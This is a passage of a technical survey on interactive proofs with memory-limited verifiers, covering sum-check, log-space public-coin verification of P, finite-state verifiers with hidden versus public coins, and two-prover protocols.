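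Each problem in LOGCFL has circuits of AND and OR gates with depth $O(\log n)$, in which every AND gate has two inputs and an OR gate may have many. To check that the output is 1, the prover and verifier follow a path down from the output gate. At an OR gate the prover chooses which input to follow, and at an AND gate the verifier chooses by tossing a coin. When they reach an input of the circuit, the verifier reads its value from the verifier's tape.

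If the output is really 0, every OR gate with value 0 has only false inputs, and every AND gate with value 0 has at least one false input. A random walk through ten AND gates therefore ends at a false input with probability at least 1/1,024. After 2,048 walks, a cheating prover escapes detection with probability about 0.14. If each path has $O(\log n)$ AND gates, the verifier needs only polynomially many walks, because $2^{O(\log n)}$ is a polynomial. With 1,000 AND gates on a path, it would need about $2^{1000}$ walks, and circuits for problems in P may be that deep.

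Fortnow also described polynomial-time verifiers by circuits whose gates take the maximum or the average of their inputs. Each gate is a configuration of the verifier, including a step count. The count rules out loops, so a program can evaluate the circuit from the bottom up, without linear programming. He showed that finding the exact value of such a circuit is as hard as any problem in P. This didn't provide a proof system for P, because a proof system needs a clear gap between the values for true and false claims. Replacing the AND gates of an ordinary circuit with averages gives the value 1 for a true claim, but may give $1-2^{-1000}$ for a false one. Fortnow conjectured that some problems in P have no public-coin proof with a verifier limited to logarithmic memory and polynomial time.

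Limiting the number of coins weakens the verifier further. Condon and Ladner showed that with $O(\log n)$ public coins it can verify only languages in LOGCFL, whereas the same number of hidden coins gives NP. Each of Fortnow's walks uses only $O(\log n)$ coins, but repeating them takes polynomially many.

### The sum-check protocol

Going beyond LOGCFL required a way to make false claims easy to detect even when the prover sees the verifier's coins. The sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan provides one. The prover commits to a polynomial, and the verifier then tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the prover doesn't benefit from seeing the point after committing.

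Suppose the prover claims to know how many assignments satisfy the formula from the earlier sections,

$$(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\lnot x_1\lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_2\lor\lnot x_3).$$

First, turn the formula into a polynomial. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace "not $a$" with $1-a$, "$a$ and $b$" with $ab$, and "$a$ or $b$" with $1-(1-a)(1-b)$. The result is

$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3)=(x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)(1-x_1+x_1x_3)(1-x_2x_3).$$

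This equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on the others, so the sum of $g$ over all eight choices of zeros and ones is the number of satisfying assignments, which is 2. To keep numbers small, the verifier does all arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime, here 101. The remainders 0 to 100 form a finite field, and each is called a field element.

1. The prover sends a polynomial in $x_1$, which it says is the sum of $g$ over the other two variables. The honest polynomial is $S_1(x_1)=1+x_1-x_1^2$. The verifier checks that $S_1(0)+S_1(1)=1+1=2$. It then picks a random field element, say $r_1=5$, and announces it. The claim to prove is now that fixing $x_1=5$ and summing over the rest gives $S_1(5)=-19$ (the same as 82, modulo 101).
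2. The prover sends a polynomial in $x_2$. The honest one is $S_2(x_2)=-15+7x_2+4x_2^2$. The verifier checks that $S_2(0)+S_2(1)=-15-4=-19$ and picks $r_2=3$. The new claim is $S_2(3)=42$.
3. The prover sends $S_3(x_3)=28-18x_3+4x_3^2$. The verifier checks that $S_3(0)+S_3(1)=28+14=42$ and picks $r_3=2$. The last claim is $g(5,3,2)=S_3(2)=8$.
4. The verifier computes $g(5,3,2)=(-7)\cdot 6\cdot(-5)=210$, which leaves remainder 8, and accepts.

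Suppose the prover claims that there are 3 satisfying assignments. The true $S_1$ would fail the first check, so the prover has to send another polynomial, such as $1+2x_1-x_1^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. This differs from $S_1$ by $x_1$, so the two agree only at $x_1=0$. With $r_1=5$, the prover must then defend the value $-14$, when the true value is $-19$. Any two different polynomials of degree two agree at at most two points, so each round gives the prover at most a 2/101 chance of turning its false claim into a true one. Over three rounds, the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 6/101, and a larger prime makes this bound as small as desired.

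The verifier can discard each polynomial after using it, but it must keep $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the last step. With 1,000 variables it would have to keep 1,000 field elements, far too many for a log-space verifier. A log-space protocol therefore needs polynomials with very few variables, or another way to compress the point that the $r_i$ define.

### Games with random configurations

In 1991, Fortnow and Lund applied the sum-check method to alternating machines. Condon presents a simplified version of their protocol. Let $A_i(I)$ be 1 if the first player can win from configuration $I$ within $i$ pairs of moves, and 0 otherwise. Let $F(I,z_1,z_2,I')$ be 1 if the first player's move $z_1$ and the opponent's reply $z_2$ take the machine from $I$ to $I'$, and 0 otherwise. Then

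$$A_i(I)=\coprod_{z_1\in\{0,1\}}\ \prod_{z_2\in\{0,1\}}\ \sum_{I'}F(I,z_1,z_2,I')\,A_{i-1}(I').$$

The sign $\coprod$ combines two values $a$ and $b$ into $a+b-ab$, so it stands for "or", and the product stands for "and". Together they express that some move by the first player works against both replies. The sum picks out the one configuration that follows.

The verifier removes these operations one at a time, as in the sum-check protocol. For the product, it checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 multiply to the claimed number, and it handles the other operations similarly. It replaces each bit of $I'$ separately with a random field element. This reduces a claim about $A_i(I)$ to a claim about $A_{i-1}(I')$, where $I'$ is now a string of random field elements. No machine could be in such a configuration, but $A_{i-1}$ is still defined there because it is a polynomial. Its degree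 stays constant however many moves remain, because $A_{i-1}$ depends on its configuration only through $F$. After the last pair of moves, the verifier computes $A_0$ without the prover's help.

The verifier checks a single number that depends on all the opponent's replies, instead of playing out one line of the game against a weak random opponent. If the number is false at one stage, it is almost certainly false at the next, so the protocol takes only polynomial time for a game of polynomial length.

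Its memory use is less satisfactory. If a configuration has $O(s)$ bits and the game lasts $t$ moves, the verifier stores $O(s)$ random field elements. The field's prime has to grow with the number of rounds, so each element takes $O(\log t)$ bits and the total is $O(s\log t)$. With a 32-bit prime, for example, a 40-bit configuration becomes a point that takes 1,280 bits to store. For problems in P, $s$ is $O(\log n)$ and $t$ is polynomial in $n$, so the verifier needs $O(\log^2 n)$ bits.

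Fortnow and Lund's full theorem reduces the memory to $O(s\log t/\log s)$, as would happen if each field element encoded about $\log s$ bits instead of one. For P this gives $O(\log^2 n/\log\log n)$. The theorem also gives log-space verifiers for NC, which contains LOGCFL and consists of the problems that polynomially many parallel processors can solve in time polynomial in $\log n$. Alternating machines solve these problems with $s=O(\log n)$ and $t$ polynomial in $\log n$, so $\log t/\log s$ is bounded by a constant and the verifier needs only $O(\log n)$ memory.

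Condon wrote in her survey that the result for P might lead one to conjecture that log-space is enough for all of P, though it wasn't clear whether the same techniques could prove this. She added that a proof might yield new algorithms for Markov decision processes that don't rely on linear programming.

### Proving a circuit layer by layer

The answer came from research with a more practical aim. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a weak device, such as a sensor, to hand a computation to a powerful but untrusted computer and check the result with little work. The honest prover in their protocol runs in polynomial time, whereas earlier protocols based on sum-check required more time from the prover, even for problems solvable in logarithmic memory.

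The computation is a circuit of additions and multiplications, arranged in layers numbered from 0 at the output to $d$ at the input. Layer $i$ defines a polynomial $\tilde V_i$ whose value at each gate's label is the value of that gate. Suppose a layer has two gates, labelled 0 and 1, with values 6 and 5. The polynomial is $\tilde V(z)=6-z$. If the prover claims that the first gate has value 7 and leaves the second at 5, the polynomial becomes $7-2z$. The two polynomials agree only at $z=1$, so modulo 101 a random point reveals the difference with probability 100/101. In general, a false value at a single gate changes the polynomial at nearly every point.

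The verifier begins with a claim about the output and works towards the input. At each stage it has one claim to check, of the form $\tilde V_{i-1}(z)=r$, and exchanges it for one claim about the next layer. Let $H$ be a small subset of the field $\mathbb F$, and label each gate with $m$ elements of $H$. Since every gate adds or multiplies two gates of the next layer,

$$\tilde V_{i-1}(z)=\sum_{p,\,u,\,w\,\in H^m}\tilde\beta(z,p)\Big[\widetilde{\mathrm{add}}(p,u,w)\big(\tilde V_i(u)+\tilde V_i(w)\big)+\widetilde{\mathrm{mult}}(p,u,w)\,\tilde V_i(u)\,\tilde V_i(w)\Big].$$

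Here "add" is 1 if gate $p$ adds gates $u$ and $w$, and "mult" is 1 if it multiplies them. Tildes mark the polynomial versions of these functions, and $\tilde\beta$ is an easily computed polynomial that gives the weight of each gate at the point $z$. One stage goes as follows.

1. The prover and verifier run the sum-check protocol on this sum. It leaves the verifier with random points $p$, $u$ and $w$ and a claim about the expression at those points.
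2. The verifier can't compute $\tilde V_i(u)$ and $\tilde V_i(w)$, which would mean running the circuit. The prover states both values, and the verifier checks that they give the claimed total.
3. The verifier now has two claims about layer $i$ and needs one. The usual method is for the prover to send the polynomial that $\tilde V_i$ forms along the line through $u$ and $w$. The verifier checks its values at the two points, picks a random point on the line and takes the value there as its new claim.

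Reducing two claims to one keeps the number of claims from doubling at every layer. After each stage, the verifier needs to store only one point and one value. At layer $d$, $\tilde V_d$ encodes the input, so the verifier evaluates it at the last point by scanning the input tape and keeping a running total.

The verifier also needs values of "add" and "mult", which describe the wiring of the whole circuit. The circuits for P are regular enough for a log-space program to print them, but evaluating the polynomial versions of "add" and "mult" may take too long. So the verifier asks the prover for these values. The prover proves they are correct with a second run of the protocol, applied to circuits for log-space computations, whose wiring is simple enough for the verifier to handle alone.

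### How the memory fell to logarithmic size

The verifier holds different numbers of random field elements in the two protocols because their labels are written differently. In Condon's version of the 1991 protocol, a configuration is written in binary, and each bit becomes a field element of $O(\log n)$ bits. Goldwasser and colleagues in effect write gate labels in base $|H|$. For a circuit of size $S$ and depth $d$, they choose $H$ so that $|H|$ is at least $\max(d, \log S)$ and at most polynomial in $d$ and $\log S$. They choose $m$ so that $|H|^m$ is at least $S$ and at most polynomial in $S$, and $\mathbb F$ so that $|\mathbb F|$ is at most polynomial in $|H|$.

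Each digit of a label then takes $\log|H|$ bits, and the field element that replaces it is longer by only a constant factor, so a whole point takes $m\log|\mathbb F|=O(m\log|H|)=O(\log S)$ bits. For example, with $2^{20}$ gates in each layer and $2^{10}$ layers, we can take $|H|=2^{10}$, $m=2$ and $|\mathbb F|=2^{30}$, and a point takes 60 bits. With binary labels, a point over the same field would have 20 elements and take 600 bits. The sum-check runs over three labels, so at its end the verifier holds $3m=6$ random elements in addition to the two in $z$.

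For a circuit of polynomial size and depth, $|H|$ is itself polynomial in $n$, so $m$ is a constant.

| Protocol, applied to P | Field elements in one point | Bits in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, simplified | $O(\log n)$ | $O(\log n)$ | $O(\log^2 n)$ |
| 1991, full theorem | $O(\log n/\log\log n)$ | $O(\log n)$ | $O(\log^2 n/\log\log n)$ |
| 2008 | $O(1)$ | $O(\log n)$ | $O(\log n)$ |

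A larger base raises the degree of the sum-check polynomials to about $|H|$ or more, so for deep circuits a single message is too long for the verifier to store. The 2008 conference paper gives the parameters but defers to the full version the proof that the rest of the verifier's work fits in $O(\log n)$ bits.

Every problem in P therefore has a public-coin proof in which the verifier uses logarithmic memory and polynomial time. This result refutes Fortnow's conjecture and removes the exponential running time from Condon's theorem. It doesn't directly provide the new algorithms Condon hoped for, because to apply the protocol to a Markov decision process, the prover needs a circuit that evaluates the process, and that circuit has to come from a polynomial-time algorithm such as linear programming.

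The verifier saves memory on every problem in P, but saves much time only when the circuit is shallow. In *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldreich (2018) gives the number of rounds as $O(\log n)$ times the depth and the verifier's time as roughly the input length plus the depth. He calls a proof "doubly efficient" if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time. Researchers later extended this idea to debates.

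### How many coins must stay hidden

A log-space verifier can check all of PSPACE in polynomial time if its coins are hidden, but only P if they are public, however long it runs. A verifier can also toss most of its coins in public and hide a few. Gezer and Say (2025) show that a log-space verifier that hides only a constant number of coins can still check only P, even with unlimited time and unlimited public coins. The result appears in *P has polynomial-time finite-state verifiers*, which is mainly about verifiers with constant memory.

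The proof replaces the verifier with one that uses only public coins. If the original verifier flips three private coins, the new one simulates it on all eight possible outcomes in parallel, giving each simulation the same public coins. It stores eight configurations instead of one, which still takes only $O(\log n)$ bits. At the end, it picks one of the eight simulations at random and adopts its decision.

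The new prover can see which simulation it is answering, so it could give different replies to two simulations that have sent it exactly the same messages. The original prover couldn't tell such simulations apart. The new verifier therefore keeps track of which simulations have had identical conversations so far, and rejects if the prover answers them differently. It also has to stop the prover from keeping a simulation going forever. It uses counters to cut off loops between coin tosses, and a clock made of coin tosses to end the whole run after an expected time that is at least doubly exponential. By Condon and Lipton's bound on halting times, the original verifier would almost certainly have rejected a false claim by then. The long running time is acceptable because Condon's theorem places every language with a public-coin log-space verifier in P, however long the verifier runs.

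To reach PSPACE, then, the number of hidden coins must grow with the input unless P = PSPACE, but it can grow slowly. The protocol in the previous section picks a new secret position in each of polynomially many rounds. Lipton's fingerprints can replace all of these with a single hidden number $r$ of $O(\log n)$ bits. The log-space verifier first plays the ordinary verifier's part with public coins. The claim that the ordinary verifier accepts the transcript translates into a formula, and the prover states the values of its variables in the two orders that Lipton's test requires. Some variables stand for symbols of the transcript. The log-space verifier adds those symbols to the first fingerprint itself during the conversation, so the prover can't substitute a different conversation. The log-space verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, from the original protocol, plus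 the small chance that two different lists have the same fingerprint.

Gezer and Say's simulation can't handle a logarithmic number of hidden coins, because it stores one configuration for every possible outcome of those coins. With $\log n$ hidden coins it would have to store $n$ configurations, far more than fit in logarithmic memory.

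## One prover, constant memory

A constant-space verifier has a fixed number of states, a coin, and a head that moves back and forth along the input. It cannot store a position in its input, so it can use neither the secret index nor the fingerprints of the earlier protocols. In the late 1980s, Dwork and Stockmeyer showed that hiding the coin flips from the prover makes a large difference for these verifiers too, and their proof doesn't depend on any conjecture about P or PSPACE.

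Without a coin or a prover, a machine like this decides exactly the regular languages. One example is the set of strings with an even number of $a$'s, since the machine only has to switch between two states at each $a$. The strings with as many $a$'s as $b$'s do not form a regular language, because the difference between the two counts can outgrow any fixed memory.

### The palindrome protocol

A palindrome reads the same in both directions, like $abba$. A log-space machine can recognise palindromes without help, using counters to compare the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. A finite-state machine can't do this because it has too little memory to keep track of its position as its head moves between the two ends. Condon describes a protocol by Dwork and Stockmeyer in which the prover helps just by reciting the input.

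1. The verifier tosses a hidden coin.
2. The prover sends a string, one symbol at a time. An honest prover sends the input.
3. After heads, the verifier moves its head through the input from left to right and compares each symbol with the one that arrives. After tails, it does the same from right to left.
4. The verifier rejects if it finds a mismatch. Otherwise it starts again, and it accepts after $k$ successful rounds.

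If the input is a palindrome, both comparisons succeed and the verifier always accepts an honest prover. If the input is $aab$, no string matches both it and its reversal, $baa$, so whatever the prover sends, at least one result of the coin toss makes the verifier reject. The prover passes each round with probability at most 1/2 and all $k$ rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$, which is 1/1,024 for ten rounds and less than one in a million for twenty. The number of coins depends only on the error we want, not on the length of the input.

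A prover who could see the coin would send $aab$ after heads and $baa$ after tails. The verifier can't wait until after the recitation to toss the coin, because it has to compare the symbols as they arrive. So this protocol fails with public coins, but a cleverer public-coin protocol might still work.

### Why public coins cannot verify palindromes

Dwork and Stockmeyer proved that no such protocol exists, even with unlimited time. In Condon's sketch of the proof, a prover cheats by combining its honest strategies for two different palindromes.

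Suppose a finite-state verifier $V$ with public coins accepts every palindrome with probability at least 3/4 when the prover is honest. Write $w^R$ for $w$ backwards, and consider palindromes of the form $ww^R$. During the conversation, $V$'s head may cross the middle many times. Each visit to the left half starts with $V$ at one end of $w$ and finishes with $V$ leaving $w$ at one of its ends. Call $V$'s state, together with the end of $w$ where the visit starts or finishes, a condition. Let $p(w,a,b)$ be the probability that a visit starting in condition $a$ finishes in condition $b$, when the prover replies as it honestly would on $ww^R$. The left half affects the rest of the computation only through these probabilities.

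If $V$ has three states, there are six ways to start a visit and six ways to finish one, so each $w$ has a table of 36 probabilities. The number of strings grows exponentially with the length of $w$, but the number of noticeably different tables grows only polynomially. Therefore, among long enough strings, there are two, $w_i$ and $w_j$, whose tables have zeros in the same places and whose other entries differ by at most a small factor $\beta$.

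For example, take strings of 1,000 letters and $\beta=1.02$. There are at most $2^{36}$ patterns of zeros, so at least $2^{964}$ of the $2^{1000}$ strings share a pattern. The nonzero probabilities are at least $c^{-1000}$ for some constant $c$. If $c$ is 16, about 140,000 steps of 2 per cent cover the range from $16^{-1000}$ to 1. This gives about $140{,}000^{36}$, or $2^{615}$, different tables, far fewer than the $2^{964}$ strings.

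The input $w_jw_i^R$ is not a palindrome. On this input, the cheating prover replies as an honest prover would on $w_jw_j^R$ while $V$'s head is in the left half, and as an honest prover would on $w_iw_i^R$ while the head is in the right half. The prover can do this because the public coins reveal where the head is, and because an honest prover's replies need to depend only on $V$'s current configuration. In the right half, $V$ behaves exactly as it would on the palindrome $w_iw_i^R$. In the left half, it behaves almost as it would on that palindrome, because the tables for $w_i$ and $w_j$ are close.

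These small differences might build up, because the head may cross the middle very many times. Leighton and Rivest proved a limit on this effect for Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the transition probabilities of two chains with $s$ states agree to within a factor $\beta$, their chances of ending in the accepting state agree to within a factor $\beta^{2s}$. Here $s$ is 9, because the chain has two states for each state of $V$ and three more for starting, accepting and rejecting. Since $1.02^{18}$ is about 1.43, $V$ accepts the false claim with probability at least $0.75/1.43$. This is more than a half, so $V$ is not sound.

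Hidden coins prevent this kind of cheating because the prover no longer knows which half the head is in. In the palindrome protocol, the hidden coin determines which end the head starts at.

Palindromes can be recognised in polynomial time, but public-coin finite-state verifiers cannot handle them. These verifiers therefore handle strictly less than P, the class that public-coin log-space verifiers handle. They also handle strictly less than finite-state verifiers with hidden coins, even if the latter must finish in polynomial time. Both separations are unconditional. For log-space verifiers with polynomial time, hiding the coins raises the class from P to PSPACE, but nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ. The counting argument fails for log-space verifiers because their number of configurations grows with the input, so the tables have polynomially many entries and there may be more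 different tables than strings.

### The input as a ruler

A finite-state verifier with hidden coins and unlimited time can check every problem that an ordinary program solves in time $2^{O(n)}$. Dwork and Stockmeyer's proof follows the log-space protocol for EXP, except that the game's referee has memory linear in $n$. The log-space verifier uses a stored index to find the cell it spot-checks in the prover's recitation. A finite-state verifier cannot store such an index, so it has to find the cell some other way.

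The verifier uses its input head to measure the distance between a cell and the same cell in the next configuration. That distance is always one configuration, so the verifier can check a cell without keeping track of its number. Suppose the input has 1,000 symbols and each configuration has 1,000 cells. When the chosen cell arrives, the verifier stores the symbols it needs and starts its head at one end of the input. It then moves the head one place for each symbol it receives. When the head reaches the other end, the next configuration's copy of the cell is arriving. If each configuration has 3,000 cells, the head crosses the input three times.

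This method can measure $3n$ or $50n$ cells but not $n^2$, because the verifier would have to count $n$ crossings. The bound is therefore $2^{O(n)}$, whereas log-space verifiers reach $2^{\text{poly}(n)}$.

A finite-state verifier also has no simple way of choosing all cells with equal probability. Condon notes that a method favouring early cells is good enough. For instance, the verifier could toss a coin at each cell and choose the first one that comes up heads. It would then choose cell 1 half the time and cell 20 about once in a million times. It would eventually choose even cell 1,000, as long as it is much less likely to stop than to choose that cell. The expected running time may then be doubly exponential in $n$.

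The best upper bound is again due to Condon and Lipton. Every problem that a finite-state verifier with hidden coins can decide lies in alternating time $2^{2^{O(n)}}$. The proof is the same as for log-space verifiers, except that the number of waiting configurations is proportional to $n$ instead of polynomial in $n$.

Dwork and Stockmeyer showed that a finite-state verifier with hidden coins can check, in polynomial time, everything that a public-coin verifier can check with linear memory in polynomial time, including at least one NP-complete problem. In polynomial time, it can also check everything that public-coin finite-state verifiers can check in unlimited time. In the proof of the second result, the prover supplies the highest acceptance probability $p(i)$ for each configuration $i$. A verifier with linear memory can then test whether these numbers satisfy the equations for a Markov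 decision process, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program to find them.

### When the verifier need not reject

All these bounds assume strong acceptance. Condon and Lipton proved that under weak acceptance, a finite-state verifier can handle every recursively enumerable problem. Their proof uses counter machines, which have a fixed program and two counters. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one from it or test whether it is zero. Such a machine can imitate any program, though very slowly. To prove that the machine accepts the input, the prover recites its whole run and writes each counter's value as a block of that many letters. The verifier can check the changes of state directly. Checking that a counter went from, say, 5,000 to 5,001 is harder, because the verifier can't count the letters in either block.

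Condon and Lipton adapted a way of comparing two blocks devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose the verifier receives $i$ copies of $a$ followed by $j$ copies of $b$ and wants to know whether $i=j$. It first checks that $i$ and $j$ leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number $p$. With $p=10$, this catches any difference smaller than 10. As the letters arrive, the verifier also tosses four series of coins:

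- two coins for each $a$;
- two coins for each $b$;
- one coin for each letter of either kind;
- another coin for each letter of either kind.

"Double" wins if at least one of the first two series is all heads and neither of the last two is. "Sum" wins if at least one of the last two is all heads and neither of the first two is. If $i=j=10$, every series has 20 coins, so double and sum are equally likely to win. If $i=10$ and $j=20$, the series have 20, 40, 30 and 30 coins. Double then wins with probability about $2^{-20}$ and sum with probability at most $2^{-29}$, a ratio of at least 512. Double is always more likely to win when the blocks are unequal, because the smaller of $2i$ and $2j$ is less than $i+j$.

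The verifier makes this comparison for every step of both counters. Double and sum each score a point only by winning every comparison in the run. Most runs produce no point, so the verifier has the prover repeat the run until one side has $q$ points. It rejects if double reaches $q$ while sum has none, and accepts otherwise. It has to remember only the two scores, a few remainders and whether each series has been all heads so far.

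With $q=10$ and $p=20$, if the claim is true and the prover honest, each point is equally likely to go to either side, so the verifier rejects with probability 1/1,024. If the claim is false, any run that ends in acceptance must contain a misstated counter. Each point then goes to sum with probability at most 1/524,289, and the verifier wrongly accepts with probability at most about 1/52,000.

This calculation assumes that the prover finishes each run. Suppose the prover claims that a program stops when it actually runs forever. The prover can truthfully recite the endless run. The verifier finds no error, but it never reaches the end of the run, so it never scores a point. Weak acceptance allows this, because for a false claim it requires only that the verifier not accept.

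Someone waiting for the verifier's decision therefore can't tell a false claim from a true one that needs more time. No program can compute, for every input, a deadline by which the verifier would probably have accepted any true claim. If one could, we could use it to calculate the verifier's best chance of accepting by the deadline and so solve the halting problem. Even true claims that involve small numbers take far too long to verify, because a single comparison of two blocks of 500 letters produces a winner only about once in $2^{998}$ attempts.

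The proof settled a question about one-way probabilistic finite automata that had been open since the late 1960s. Condon and Lipton put the prover's recitation on the automaton's input tape and showed that no program can always determine whether such an automaton accepts at least one string with high probability. In a 2009 blog post, *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, Lipton presented the result as evidence that randomness can make a weak model of computation universal.

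### A few hidden coins and many public ones

The palindrome protocol uses the same number of coins however long the input is. *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness* (Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2011) shows that finite-state verifiers with a constant number of hidden coins can check exactly NL. A log-space verifier with a constant number of coins can also check only NL. If the coins are public, a finite-state verifier can check only the regular languages, which it can recognize without a prover.

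To check membership in an NL language, the verifier uses imagined reading heads in place of memory. The position of one head on an input of $n$ symbols carries about $\log n$ bits, so a finite-state machine with several independent heads can simulate a log-space machine. The verifier has only one real head, so it asks the prover to report what all the imagined heads are reading at each step. It secretly chooses one of them, follows it with its own head, and rejects if a report about it is false. The number of imagined heads is fixed, so a fixed number of hidden coins is enough to choose one.

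Gezer and Say also gave this verifier public coins. They proved that with a constant number of hidden coins and an expected polynomial number of public ones, finite-state verifiers can verify exactly the languages in P, provided they may run forever with some small probability. They start with Goldwasser and colleagues' public-coin log-space verifier for P, replace its memory with extra heads, and then let the prover report what those heads read.

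The prover can now keep the verifier running forever. In the simulation of a log-space machine, one head often has to wait while another moves to the end of the input. If the verifier is following the waiting head, the prover can keep reporting that the other hasn't arrived yet. In most rounds, therefore, the verifier follows no head. It treats every report as true and uses its own head as a clock, moving it along the input in random walks directed by the public coins. The clock runs for expected polynomial time, and the verifier rejects if the clock runs out before the simulation ends.

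Suppose there are seven heads, and in each round the verifier follows any given one with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise uses the clock. To keep a round going forever, the prover has to lie about at least one head, and it succeeds only if the verifier is following one of the other six, which has probability at most 6/1,024, or about 0.6 per cent. The prover can't make many such attempts, because nearly all end in rejection when the clock runs out.

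The prover could instead try to get a false claim accepted. In each round, the public coins favour the false claim with probability at most 1/2. Otherwise the prover must lie about a head, and the verifier catches the lie with probability at least 1/1,024. The prover therefore succeeds in a round with probability at most $1-1/2048$, and about 9,430 rounds reduce its overall chance to 1 per cent. Each round uses ten hidden coins, so this takes about 94,300 coins, regardless of input size. If the verifier follows heads less often, it is less likely to run forever but needs more rounds.

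These verifiers can't verify any language outside P, because even log-space verifiers with a constant number of hidden coins can't. Adding a constant number of hidden coins therefore expands the class of languages that finite-state verifiers can verify from one that doesn't include palindromes to all of P.

The time bound has to be on the average running time. A finite-state verifier has only $O(n)$ configurations on an input of length $n$. If it can return to one of them, it has a positive probability of doing so enough times to exceed any fixed limit. Gezer and Say conclude that any worst-case time limit would confine such a verifier to linear time.

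Repeating a protocol makes wrong acceptance less likely, but it does not reduce the prover's opportunities to start a loop. With a constant number of hidden coins and no public ones, finite-state verifiers for NL can make the chance of wrong acceptance as small as desired. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, reports that known single-prover methods can make the combined chance of wrong acceptance and looping that small only for part of NL. The paper removes the corresponding limit for debates judged by a finite-state machine.

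### Open questions about polynomial time

It isn't known whether the small chance of looping is necessary. Gezer and Say ask whether finite-state verifiers that halt with probability 1 can check all of P in expected polynomial time, even with no limit on how many coin flips they hide from the prover. Such verifiers can check every context-free language and some NP-complete problems. This doesn't settle the question, because translating a problem in P into an NP-complete one may produce an input of $n^3$ symbols, and the verifier still has only the original $n$ symbols with which to measure lengths.

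Gezer and Say's verifier also rejects some true claims, because its clock can run out too early. Any proof system with an ordinary polynomial-time verifier can be changed to remove this kind of error, but whether the same holds for finite-state verifiers is open.

Dwork and Stockmeyer asked whether a finite-state verifier that tosses only public coins and runs in expected polynomial time can check anything beyond the regular languages. Gezer and Say still listed this question as open in October 2025. Without a prover, such a machine recognises only regular languages. Freivalds's method for recognising strings of $n$ $a$'s followed by $n$ $b$'s, for example, takes exponential time.

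Condon, Hellerstein and colleagues (1998) proved in *On the Power of Finite Automata with Both Nondeterministic and Probabilistic States* that a verifier whose head moves only from left to right can check only regular languages. They also proved that, if the head can move both ways, a nonregular language and its complement (the same problem with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped) cannot both have such verifiers. So if the complement of every language these two-way verifiers can check is also one they can check, they can check only regular languages.

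The proof uses a table with a row for every string $x$ and a column for every string $y$ of length at most $n$. The entry is 1 if $x$ followed by $y$ belongs to the language. A tile is a set of rows and columns with a 1 at every crossing, and the proof concerns how many tiles are needed to cover all the 1s. For palindromes made of two halves of ten letters, each row and column in the relevant part of the table contains a single 1, so covering them takes 1,024 tiles.

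If a language has a polynomial-time public-coin verifier, its number of tiles is at most polynomial in $\log n$. The argument builds on Dwork and Stockmeyer's method of finding strings that the verifier treats almost alike. But for every nonregular language, either the language or its complement needs at least $2^{c\sqrt{\log n}}$ tiles for infinitely many $n$, where $c$ is a positive constant. This bound eventually exceeds any polynomial in $\log n$. Counting tiles can't settle the whole question, because some nonregular languages need only $O(\log n)$ tiles.

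Dwork and Stockmeyer also found evidence that the prover can help in polynomial time. A prover can help a public-coin verifier recognize strings of odd length with a $b$ in the middle by pointing to the middle. The verifier can then use Freivalds's coin tosses to check that the two sides are equally long, but not in polynomial time. Suppose each string $x$ is followed by $2^{|x|}$ copies of the symbol #, where $|x|$ is the length of $x$. Time exponential in $|x|$ is then polynomial in the length of the whole input. On these padded inputs, a polynomial-time public-coin verifier can check whether $x$ has a $b$ in the middle, which no finite-state machine can do with coins alone. This doesn't give a nonregular language that such verifiers can check, because they can't check that the padding has the right length.

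## Several cooperating provers

With one prover, a finite-state verifier compares successive configurations of a program by using the length of its input to match positions, so the program can't need much more memory than the input has symbols. With two provers who can't talk to each other, the verifier can run a program that needs any amount of memory. It asks the provers to store its working tape in a form that neither can read and that neither can alter without risking detection.

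Both provers want the verifier to accept. They may agree on a plan beforehand, but during the proof each sees only the input and the verifier's messages to it. The verifier has a separate communication cell for each prover. As Condon explains, a verifier can ask the two provers overlapping questions and compare their answers. This idea was later used in AI debate as cross-examination. The storage method uses the separation differently, by having each prover hold the numbers that would let the other forge.

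The first results came in 1988, when Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz announced in *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (1990) that log-space verifiers with cooperating provers can check every problem solvable in time bounded by a tower of exponentials of fixed height, and some problems that are not. A year later Feige and Shamir, and independently Condon and Lipton, showed that even a finite-state verifier that reads its input once, from left to right, can check every recursive problem. Feige and Shamir's work appeared in a journal as *Multi-oracle interactive protocols with constant space verifiers* (Shamir and Feige, 1992).

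### Storing a tape with two provers

The verifier encodes each tape symbol as a number smaller than a fixed prime $q$ and splits this number into two shares that add up to it modulo $q$. The first share is random and goes to prover 1, and the second goes to prover 2. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $q-1$, so neither prover learns anything about the symbol.

The verifier also has to notice if a prover returns a different share from the one it received. Dimitrijevs and Yakaryılmaz (2018), in *Probabilistic verification of all languages*, write out a way of signing the stored entries. Number the shares $m_1, m_2, m_3, \dots$ along the tape, so that prover 1 holds the odd-numbered ones and prover 2 the even-numbered ones. The verifier secretly picks random numbers $a$, $b$ and $r_0$ below $q$. With each share $m_i$ it sends a new random number $r_i$ and the signature

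$$s_i = a\,m_i + b\,r_i + r_{i-1} \pmod q.$$

In Dimitrijevs and Yakaryılmaz's own version, $m_i$ is the tape symbol, so each prover can read every second cell. This is enough for some purposes, but Shamir and Feige's theorem about polynomial time requires the contents to be hidden from the provers too.

To carry out one step of a program, the verifier asks for all the entries in order. It checks each signature with the random number from the previous entry, adds the two shares of each cell, and sends back new shares, random numbers and signatures. The symbol in a cell also records whether the program's head is there. When the verifier reaches the marked cell, it changes the symbol and moves the mark as the program requires, holding back one cell in case the head moves left. It remembers only $a$, $b$ and a few other numbers below $q$ at a time, however long the tape is. Each step takes one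 pass over the tape, so a program that makes 1,000 steps on 1,000 cells takes about a million cell readings.

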